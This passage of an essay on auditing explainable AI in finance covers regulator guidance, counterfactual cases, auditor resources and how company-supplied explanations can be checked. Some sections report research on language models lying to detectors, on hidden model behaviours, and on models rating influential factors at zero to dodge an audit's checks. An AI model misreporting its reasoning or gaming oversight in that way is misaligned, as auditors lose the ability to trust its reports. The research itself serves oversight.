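Supervisors of banks and insurers have considered this difference between audiences. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviews official guidelines on financial models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mention explainability by name, but many imply it, for example by calling for people who didn't build a model to judge whether its design is sound, and for directors to understand the model well enough to challenge it.

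The International Association of Insurance Supervisors advises insurers to adapt their explanations to the audience, because auditors and supervisors need more technical detail than policyholders. It suggests that an insurer could use a complex model provided it also uses a tool such as LIME or Shapley values, but should consider a simpler model if the risk is high or the tool has serious limitations.

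Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, as long as the bank has adequate safeguards. They would be stricter about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, because a hidden mistake could leave the bank without enough money to cover its losses. They also want supervisors to train their staff to evaluate AI models, because staff can use more technical detail only if they understand it.

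Supervisors and banks may want explanations of different scope. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, found this difference when they interviewed staff at three banks and two supervisory authorities about consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering. The Dutch central bank had made explainability a central principle for financial AI two years earlier, according to DNB's *Perspectives on Explainable AI in The Financial Sector*, but that hadn't settled what the principle required. The question is now urgent in Canada. In July, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported that banks and insurers there had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions.

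### Matching the explanation to the question

Five common audit questions call for different evidence, and explanations help with some much more than others:

| Audit question | Evidence that helps most | Explanation that helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do groups get unequal outcomes? | Decisions, group membership and relevant facts such as income | None is needed to find a gap; one that concentrates on differences between the groups can help trace the cause |
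| Did the system use a forbidden factor? | The list of inputs, matched pairs, and data on inputs that could stand in for the factor | A counterfactual that changes only that factor, or a readable model |
| Does the system predict the wrong thing? | Design documents and a measure of the real goal | An account of what the model predicts and why someone chose it |
| Was one contested decision right? | The person's data, the rule actually applied and comparable cases | Several counterfactuals, or a feature attribution with a stated comparison |
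| Does the system have a hidden behaviour? | Many varied tests, training data and model internals | Descriptions of activations, as leads to test |

A Finnish case shows how useful the right counterfactual can be. *What to explain when explaining is difficult?* (Asghari, Birner et al., 2021) describes a man with no bad credit history who was refused a loan by the finance company Svea Ekonomi. The company at first said it didn't have to give reasons. An investigation then found that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, lived in a city, or spoken Swedish instead of Finnish as his first language. His income and individual credit rating had played no part. In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened a €100,000 fine if it continued.

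These counterfactuals would have been poor advice for a customer, since two of the three concern his sex and first language. An explanation tool that offered only changes he could realistically make would have shown only the third, moving to a city. The investigators needed the other two to establish discrimination.

Explanations of individual outputs help least when the model is designed to predict the wrong quantity. In the American health-care case, SHAP could have divided each patient's predicted cost perfectly among the inputs without showing that cost was a poor measure of need. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, which involved a contested decision, the court-appointed expert wanted other people's scores for comparison as well as the formula.

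Evidence from inside a model can distract an investigator looking for hidden behaviours, as it sometimes did in AuditBench. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) proposes a useful check on reports that cite such evidence. The researchers deliberately supply internal evidence from the wrong case and measure whether the report still relies on it. If it does, the evidence may make the report look better supported without improving its conclusions.

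### A regulator who can understand only part of the model

An economic model makes the case for matching explanations to questions more precise. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, imagine a regulator that oversees a lender. The lender wants accurate predictions of who will repay, while the regulator also wants to avoid large differences between groups. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to understand fully, so the regulator relies on a simplified explanation:

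1. The regulator chooses a few inputs, and the explanation is the linear formula in those inputs that best fits the model's scores.
2. The regulator decides what weights that formula must have.
3. The lender chooses any model it likes, as long as the explanation of the model has those weights.

Blattner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the lender obeys the regulator on the part of the model that the explanation covers and does what it prefers with the rest. The choice of which inputs the explanation covers therefore determines what the regulator can control.

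One way to choose is to look for the inputs that best summarise the model as a whole, as many explanation tools do. Blattner and colleagues call this an *agnostic* explanation. In their lending data, they chose the inputs that best predict repayment. A *targeted* explanation instead uses the inputs most closely related to the disagreement between the regulator and the lender. If they disagree about differences between groups, those are the inputs that best predict which group an applicant belongs to:

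$$S_{\text{agnostic}} = \arg\min_{S}\,\min_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(y - x_S'\beta)^2\right] \qquad S_{\text{targeted}} = \arg\min_{S}\,\min_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(g - x_S'\beta)^2\right]$$

Here S is the small set of inputs in the explanation, x_S is an applicant's values for those inputs, and β is the inputs' weights. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise, and g is 1 if the applicant belongs to the majority group.

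Suppose the regulator of the lender with the four scores can understand the average effect of only one input. A high income adds 40 points on average and postcode 1 adds 30, so income summarises the model better. The regulator could then set how much income counts, but this would not change the gap between the ethnic groups, because both groups have the same incomes. Group A would still score 41 on average and group B 59.

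A targeted explanation would use the postcode, which predicts an applicant's ethnic group much better than income does. Suppose the regulator requires the average effect of the postcode to be zero and the lender keeps everything else in its model. The scores become:

| | Postcode 0 | Postcode 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 35 | 25 |
| High income | 65 | 75 |

Both groups now average 50, so the targeted explanation has eliminated the gap in scores. But the lender still approves anyone who scores 35 or more. It now refuses low-income applicants in postcode 1 instead of those in postcode 0, which raises group A's approval rate from 60% to 90% and lowers group B's from 90% to 60%. The regulator has unintentionally reversed the gap in approvals and would need an outcome test to notice.

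The reversal happens because income and postcode interact, and the regulator controls only the postcode's average effect. A regulator that cares about approvals should therefore also measure them, as Blattner and colleagues did with real data.

### Evidence from 300,000 credit files

Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a complex model on 518 variables to predict who would repay over the next two years, and assumed that the lender would approve anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The files didn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. Each explanation used five variables. For comparison, they tried a simple linear model with five variables.

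| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average scores (percentage points) | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Simple, the lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, the regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |
| Complex, with agnostic explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, with targeted explanation | About zero | 4.0 | 0.103 |

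The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the actual outcome. With a targeted explanation, the gap in approvals almost disappeared and the error rose by about 10%. Restricting the lender to a simple model raised the error by 18% to 22% and left a larger gap.

The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of explanation is weaker. The agnostic explanation removed about four fifths of the approval gap, and it did almost as well as the targeted one on average scores. Blattner and colleagues also studied a regulator that worries about a recession. The error in a recession was 0.178 for the unrestricted model and 0.156 with either kind of explanation, although the targeted one did very slightly better. A summary of average behaviour can fail a regulator completely, as in the example with the four scores, but it didn't do so for these borrowers.

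The comparison with simple models also matters for Rudin's proposal to require readable ones. Blattner and colleagues prove that a complex model with an explanation serves the regulator better than a simple one whenever a few inputs capture the regulator's disagreement with the lender more accurately than they capture the regulator's ideal model. If the disagreement is very large or hard to describe, the regulator should require a simple model. Supporters of readable models can reasonably object that a linear formula with five variables is a weak competitor. A GAM might have predicted much better, but the study didn't include one.

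The regulator in this model also has more power than most real auditors. It receives an accurate explanation, knows which harm it is looking for, and can order the lender to change the weights. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong would have to start with a broad search.

### How Goyal, Cen and Ho measured what auditors need

Explanations are only one thing an auditor might ask for. Goyal and colleagues, whose study appeared in November 2026, compared three others. They called the small neural networks that stood in for auditors *probes*, and varied the probes' resources one at a time and in combination:

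- **Access** started with the model's final output and then added its degree of confidence and its internal layers, working backwards from the output towards the input.
- **Data** meant the number of queries the auditor could make, or the number of recorded conversations she could study.
- **Computing power** meant the size of the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points. Connecting the combinations that performed equally well shows how much of one resource can replace another.

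| | Fairness gaps | False responses | Lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the probe does | Estimates the gap between two groups' average predictions | Decides whether a reported response really belongs to the query | Decides whether a reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
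| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |

For fairness gaps, the researchers measured the average error of the estimate. For the other two tasks they used *AUROC*, which measures how well a detector separates two kinds of case. Take one lie and one honest reply at random. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives the lie the higher suspicion score, with ties counting as half:

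$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{lie}} > s_{\text{honest}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{lie}} = s_{\text{honest}})$$

Suppose a detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest replies 0.7 and 0.2. The lie has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of a lie with an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

### Fairness gaps need data, and false responses need access

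The classifiers in the fairness task took five inputs, one of which was the person's group. The researchers trained some classifiers to have large gaps and others to have small ones. When the probe was reasonably large, more queries reduced its error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to more of the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. Her main problem is chance variation in which applicants she tests. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 90% of another. If she tests two applicants from each group, her estimate of the 30-point gap will typically be off by about 41 points. With 50 from each group, the typical error falls to about 8 points, but more access to the lender's model would not give her those extra applicants.

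In the false-response task, the developer sometimes answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. When the probe could see only the prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. An "approved" with no explanation could be the answer to almost any application, so the auditor has nothing to compare it with.

Some kinds of access helped more than others. On average, the model's confidence raised the AUROC by 0.08, and the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it keeps information about the query that later layers lose. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

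### Lies, and lies of a new kind

In the third task, the probes examined four open-weight language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true or false, after an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. These are the average AUROCs:

| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
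| --- | --- | --- |
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one internal layer and 100 conversations did slightly better than one with 30 times as many conversations and no internal layers. Almost all of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

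The models differed considerably. From the text of the replies alone, the probes reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, where deeper layers also continued to help. If a regulator relied on the Gemma results and let developers give auditors one layer and keep the rest private, an auditor of Mistral's model could have too little access.

The probes had been trained and tested on the same kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues then tested them on other kinds. In one, a model denied knowing something after a user had announced a harmful purpose. In another, it gave a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In a third, it contradicted how it had previously described itself. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the second of these kinds, the probes for two of the models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

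Once the probe had access to internal layers, more data generally lowered the AUROC, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, and more access also lowered it for some lies. This is probably because the probes had learned to detect signs of an instruction to deceive, which are missing when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who chose a detector because it scored 0.99 in a developer's test could badly overestimate how well it would detect lies that nobody had requested.

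A detector with a high AUROC can also give an auditor many false alarms, because AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks replies. Suppose ten of 1,000 replies are lies, and the detector catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest replies. The auditor would have to investigate about 50 honest replies to find the nine lies.

The classifiers learned from artificial data, and other audit methods might do better with the same resources. Some of the published comparisons also use the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which may overstate the probes' performance. The broad pattern is still convincing for fairness gaps, where the statistics predict it, and for false responses, where a prediction alone gives auditors nothing to check. It is less certain for lies, because the results depended heavily on the model and the kind of lie.

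None of the probes explained why a reply was suspicious. In the tasks where access to internals helped, it only improved a score. The auditor could use that score to decide which replies to investigate first, but to show a developer or a court that a reply was a lie, she would need evidence that the model had answered the same question correctly elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues used the same kind of evidence to label the lies.

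## Whether an explanation supplied by the audited organisation can be checked

The regulator in Blattner and colleagues' model can rely on the lender's explanation. Real auditors often get explanations from the company they are auditing, which may prefer that they find nothing. An explanation can also contradict the decision it is meant to explain, as Dun & Bradstreet's apparently did in Vienna. An auditor therefore needs a way to check the explanation, but this is only worth doing if it takes less work than testing the company's model herself.

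### Many defensible explanations, and one party chooses

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations lose their purpose when the party writing the explanation and the party receiving it have opposed interests, even if the explanation contains nothing false. This is the case when a bank refuses a loan and writes the explanation for a customer who wants to contest the refusal. Engineers debugging their own model, by contrast, all want the most helpful explanation.

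Their argument depends on the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Someone has to decide what counts as a reason, and the company makes four choices that affect the result:

- the explanation method
- the method's settings
- the model, since many different models are about equally accurate
- the reference data with which some methods compare the person.

The last choice can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of the lender with the four scores, comparing the refused applicant with someone from her own area removed her postcode from the SHAP explanation, even though the explanation was calculated correctly.

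Bordt and colleagues found large differences between explanations on real data too. When they used four methods to explain a model's prediction about one person's income, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of the 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to the ninth. On a German dataset of bank customers with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. Other researchers have shown that companies can deliberately produce misleading explanations, but Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such deception.

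They then argue that an outside examiner has to be able to query the model to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with it. Once she can do that, they think she should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates on data she chose herself. Access to the source code and training data would let her check whether the company had used an explanation method properly, but not whether it had picked the correct explanation, because there is no correct explanation.

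The claim that no true reason exists is most convincing for feature attributions. A counterfactual is either true or false, so the company can only choose which true one to report. Even an attribution is a definite calculation once the method, settings and reference data are fixed. A regulator that fixed all three in advance would remove much of the company's freedom, though the company could still choose among equally accurate models.

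### When methods disagree

Conflicting explanations also trouble people who have no reason to mislead anyone. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as SHAP and LIME. Of these, 22 usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when two methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature had counted for or against someone, but they accepted differences in the numbers themselves, since SHAP and LIME measure different things. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

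Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. If a company's own experts have no principled way to choose, an auditor can't easily accuse the company of choosing wrongly.

### Looking for cherry-picked counterfactuals

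She could instead ask whether the company followed its own rule for choosing explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) calls a counterfactual cherry-picked if the company's real procedure produced another one that ranks higher by the company's own criterion. In the paper's example, a bank tells a woman that she would have received a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She would also have received it if she had been a man. The bank says it prefers explanations that change the fewest facts, so it should have given her the second explanation.

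Hinns and colleagues simulated an audit in which the company disclosed its model, its code and its random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). The company avoided counterfactuals that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship. Whether the auditor noticed depended on the criterion the company had stated:

- If the company said it chose the counterfactual closest to the person's actual data, ten cases were enough to expose it.
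- If it said it changed the fewest facts, the same ten cases revealed nothing. When the auditor looked at 100 cases, eight exposed the company.

The second criterion is weaker because many counterfactuals change the same number of facts, so the company can choose among them. If 8% of cases would expose the company, an auditor would need to check 36 random cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. She would never catch the lender with the four scores this way, because its two counterfactuals each change one fact and it could always report the one about income without breaking its rule.

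Detecting cherry-picking gets much harder when the company discloses less. Hinns and colleagues tried measuring the quality of the explanations instead, but changing the random seed often affected quality more than cherry-picking did. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive facts changed fewer facts on average than the unrestricted ones, and so looked better.

If the auditor runs the company's code and gets the same explanation, she knows that the stated procedure could have produced it, but not whether the company first tried other procedures without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend settling the procedure beforehand, with declared random seeds and common standards for fields such as banking.

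### How many cases an auditor would need

An auditor who can't query the model may have only a collection of past decisions and their explanations, like the one a group of customers could assemble by pooling their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases the auditor would need in order to check whether the explanations match the model.

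They treat an explanation of a decision about person x as having two parts. One is a region R, the set of similar people to whom the explanation applies. The other is a simple rule g that should give the same decisions as the model f within that region. The *local loss* is how often the rule is wrong there:

$$L(x) = \Pr\left[\,g(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R\,\right]$$

Here x′ is a randomly chosen person from the region. The auditor picks a tolerance γ, and the *explainability loss* is the proportion of people whose explanations are wrong at least that often:

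$$L_\gamma = \Pr\left[\,L(x) \ge \gamma\,\right]$$

Suppose the lender with the four scores explains every refusal with the rule "we refuse people with low incomes". The region is everyone with a low income. Half of these people live in postcode 1 and get their loans, so the local loss is 0.5. The lender refuses a quarter of all applicants, so if it explains its approvals correctly and the auditor tolerates a local loss of up to 0.1, the explainability loss is 0.25.

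This false rule is easy to expose because it applies to half of all applicants. If ten low-income applicants are chosen at random, the chance that all of them were refused, as the rule predicts, is less than one in a thousand. A narrow explanation is much harder to check because the auditor may never see anyone else it applies to.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write λ for the proportion of the population in the smallest region. They prove that, for any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations that give the auditor at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate if her number of cases n is no more than

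$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

Here ε is the larger of the two error margins she allows in her estimate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the number of cases she needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also describe a successful method for which the number of cases grows at about the same rate, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

A constructed example shows how small the regions can get. Each explanation in it is a linear rule for the people within a certain distance. For some people, the rule must either be wrong at least a sixth of the time or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. The table shows how many cases an auditor would need in order to expect ten from the region. These figures are a rough guide to how much data an audit needs, not the bound itself.

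| Region | Share of population | Cases needed to expect ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-income applicants at the lender | 1 in 2 | 20 |
| Constructed example, 10 inputs | 1 in 19,683 | About 197,000 |
| Constructed example, 20 inputs | 1 in 1.16 billion | 11.6 billion |

With 20 inputs, the auditor would need more cases than there are people on Earth. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of customers can never audit such explanations and that someone with more access to the model must do it. This conclusion is too strong for simple tabular data, where they accept that the short rules Anchors produces can be useful and checkable. Their framework also leaves out Shapley values, which don't come with a region or a rule, so the result doesn't directly apply to SHAP.

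Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, because a company could get a perfect score with explanations that each apply to only one person, such as "we refused you because you are you". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also points out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful without providing any tangible information.

### What an honest counterfactual can save

Explanations can save an auditor a lot of work if she can trust them. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a particular input, such as a postcode. Without explanations, she can use matched-pair testing on random applications. If the input changes the decision in 1% of pairs, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding such a pair.

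Suppose an auditor knows that the company's model is linear: it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and approves anyone whose total reaches a threshold. For each query, the company truthfully reports the decision and the closest counterfactual, which is the smallest overall change to the inputs that would alter the decision. Yadav and colleagues prove that one query is enough for her audit.

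An invented lender shows why. It calculates

$$\text{score} = 3 \times \text{income} + 0 \times \text{age} + 4 \times \text{neighbourhood wealth}$$

with each input in suitable units, and approves anyone who scores at least 10. The auditor doesn't know the weights. She submits an applicant with the values (1, 2, 0.5), who scores 5 and gets a refusal. The shortest route to the threshold changes each input in proportion to its weight:

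$$x' = x + \frac{10-5}{3^2+0^2+4^2}\,(3,\,0,\,4) = (1,\,2,\,0.5) + (0.6,\,0,\,0.8) = (1.6,\,2,\,1.3)$$

The new applicant scores 4.8 + 5.2 = 10 and gets the loan. The auditor compares the two applicants and sees that neighbourhood wealth changed, so the model uses it. Age didn't change, so its weight must be zero. She now knows which inputs matter, but not their weights.

The method works only with the closest counterfactual, which usually changes every input the model uses. A customer would probably find it more helpful to hear that she needed an income of 2.67, which would also bring her score to 10. That statement is true, but the auditor would learn nothing about the neighbourhood from it.

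Other explanations help less reliably. Yadav and colleagues found that rules from Anchors may add nothing in the worst case, though typical rules more than halved the number of queries needed on an income dataset. For decision trees, they used the path of yes-or-no questions that led to each decision. To find out whether one tree used gender, an auditor needed an average of 11 queries with these paths and 248 with random testing. For a larger tree that predicted credit-card default, the numbers were 54 and 905.

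### Why the two results don't conflict

The two results look contradictory, but they describe auditors in very different positions:

| | Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg | Yadav and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the company honest? | The auditor can't assume so | Yes |
| Who chooses the cases? | Chance | The auditor |
| What does she know about the model? | Nothing | Its general form, such as linear |
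| What does she want to know? | Whether the explanations match the model | Whether the model uses a certain input |

Yadav and colleagues also consider the case where the company reports its decisions truthfully but may give false explanations. The auditor could check a rule from Anchors by sampling people it covers. Using a standard formula, she would need about 18,400 people to estimate how often the rule holds, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of one percentage point. Random testing needs only about 300 pairs to detect an input that matters in 1% of them. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring such explanations when the company is likely to lie, which supports Bordt and colleagues' advice.

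Counterfactuals are partly an exception, because an auditor can confirm with one query that the stated change alters the decision. Confirming that no closer counterfactual exists is much harder, and the one-query check depends on that.

An explanation can reveal a fault more easily than it can clear a company. It can help even an examiner who can query the model, so Bordt and colleagues go slightly too far in calling explanations useless to her. If the company admits that postcodes matter, for instance, she knows to test for their effect, though a company with something to hide is unlikely to make many such admissions.

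### Repeat tests and stability checks

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for a forbidden reason and gives them an innocent one. It proves that a customer with one decision and one explanation cannot tell whether the explanation is false, because an innocent rule could always have produced the same decision. She needs a second case that is the same in every legitimate respect but has a different outcome. If the bouncer blames someone's white shoes and then lets in another person wearing them, the shoes weren't the real reason.

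To see how often such pairs turn up, Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks on the German bank data. They treated four inputs as forbidden and replaced a customer's values with those of other customers. Replacing sex and marital status changed only 0.27% of decisions, while replacing all four inputs changed 4.25%. If a proportion p of pairs reveals the problem, the chance of finding at least one in n pairs is

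$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For 99% confidence, this formula gives about 1,700 pairs for sex and marital status and 107 for all four inputs. Le Merrer and Trédan's estimates are higher, at 2,555 and 160. A regulator that can query the model automatically could test that many pairs, but a single customer realistically could not. If the decision is the same within every pair tested, the auditor can conclude only that the forbidden inputs rarely matter.

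Another check is to alter a case very slightly and see whether the explanation changes. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, did this with models that predict malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar from 83 inputs. A score of 1 means that the explanation stayed the same:

| Model | SHAP | LIME |
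| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.902 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost | 0.978 | 0.658 |
| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.738 |

An auditor could reasonably distrust an explanation that changes a lot when the case barely does, but a stable explanation isn't necessarily a good one. A lender that gave income as the reason for every refusal would get a perfect stability score. SHAP's highest stability score was for XGBoost, where it had given every input a share of zero in some cases. The dataset has only 253 records, so the exact figures may not carry over to other data.

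### Checking the answers against private data

All these tests assume that the company answers the auditor's queries with the model it uses on its customers. Yadav and colleagues admit that no query could reveal the substitution if the decisions and explanations all came from a different model. They suggest that the company could give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead. Cryptographic proofs might also show that the answers came from the model used on customers.

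*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies what an auditor can do without such help. She collects her own cases whose correct answers she knows, such as people whose employment status she has verified, and includes them among her queries. If the company has adjusted its answers to look fair, some will probably be wrong, and too many errors on the known cases suggest that it isn't using its real model.

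Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always appear both fair and honest if it knows which answers the auditor would consider plausible. The auditor therefore has to keep her data secret, and a public benchmark offers no protection against this kind of deception.

Secrecy isn't always enough either. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups without arousing suspicion. When the researchers gave the auditor up to 5,000 cases, this gap fell to zero for only one task, recognising whether someone was smiling. Honest models make few mistakes on this easy task, so extra ones stand out. On a harder task, where the best honest models get 20% of cases wrong, an auditor can't treat an error rate of 18% as suspicious.

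Lending is probably one of the harder cases, because nobody can predict repayment very accurately and refused applicants never get the chance to repay. An auditor's private data would be more useful for a model that reads bank statements, because the auditor can look up the correct answer.

### Choosing which claims to check

An auditor who can make only a few checks might choose to check the factors that the explanation presents as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) shows that this rewards a model for leaving out factors that influenced its answer. In the paper, a language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor checks a rating by altering that part of the input several times and measuring how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared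 difference between this frequency and the rating.

Even a truthful rating incurs a penalty, because a few tests give only a rough result. If a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor tests it three times, the average penalty for the correct rating of 0.5 is

$$\frac{0.5 \times (1-0.5)}{3} \approx 0.083$$

A rating of zero avoids the penalty if the auditor never checks factors rated zero. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always gave the ratings with the lowest expected penalty. When the auditor checked factors in proportion to their ratings, the agent rated 36.9% of the factors at zero to avoid checks. When the auditor made the same number of checks but used 10% of them on factors chosen without regard to the ratings, about 98% of the agent's ratings were truthful.

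Five real language models also left out factors when the researchers showed them the expected penalties, but they adapted much less when they had to infer the incentive. A company preparing for an audit has more reason to work out that incentive. An auditor of the lender should therefore change the postcode in some of her test applications, even if none of the lender's letters mentions postcodes.

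## Whether explanations reveal the faults that audits look for

The explanations a company gives an auditor can fail to reveal a fault even when the company hides nothing. This is most likely when the auditor doesn't know which fault to look for.

Explanations have exposed some faults. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, recall an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Researchers call such cues *spurious* because they accompany the right answer in the training data but have no connection with it. The tag and the snow are easy to see once an explanation highlights them, but many faults are harder to recognise.

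### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images for one answer. To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had classified differently and counted how often the model switched to that answer. They called a model faulty if it switched on more than 85% of the images, and sound if it switched on fewer than 10%.

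They tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps, a form of feature attribution for images, highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. *Concept activation* measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When an image contained the tag, the faulty models' heat maps usually highlighted it, but the sound models' often did too. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, the four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on faulty models and between 0.46 and 0.61 on sound ones. An auditor could therefore wrongly suspect a model that ignores the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

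The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
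| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

Only people who knew about the possible cues and had concept activation tended to reject the model. The explanations made the others more doubtful, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3, but a rating in the middle of the scale wouldn't stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain useful information that people can't see. They trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model. On images of simple shapes, it was right 71% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the classifier had learned from 70 faulty models with the same cue, and an auditor who doesn't know the cue has no such examples.

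Researchers have since worked on tools that suggest which faults to look for. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links each prediction to regions of specific training images, which exposed small patches that ordinary heat maps had missed. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches a vision model's activations for candidate cues. Suppressing the cues it found substantially raised accuracy for the worst-served group on two standard datasets. Delzer and Bender found that an older approach, which clusters large numbers of heat maps, worked poorly with complex features and with data in which very few images lacked the cue.

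*UNMASK* (2026) adds a statistical check for models that classify text. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model that rates film reviews treats a famous director's name as a sign of praise. The auditor collects negative reviews that mention the director and negative reviews that don't. If the model rates 30% of the first group as positive but only 10% of the second, the name is probably misleading it. *UNMASK* then edits the texts to confirm the effect.

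### When a protected trait gets a share of zero

An auditor looking for discrimination knows which traits to check, such as sex or ethnic group. She might calculate a trait's feature attribution to see whether it is zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that this test works for a linear model whose inputs are statistically independent of one another. For such a model, the trait's Shapley value is zero exactly when the model's output is independent of the trait.

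Real inputs are seldom independent, and the same paper gives a counterexample in which one input is the square of another. Here is a version with numbers. A lender records income as x = −1 for low, 0 for average and 1 for high, and approves anyone who scores at least 60:

$$\text{score} = 50 + 20x$$

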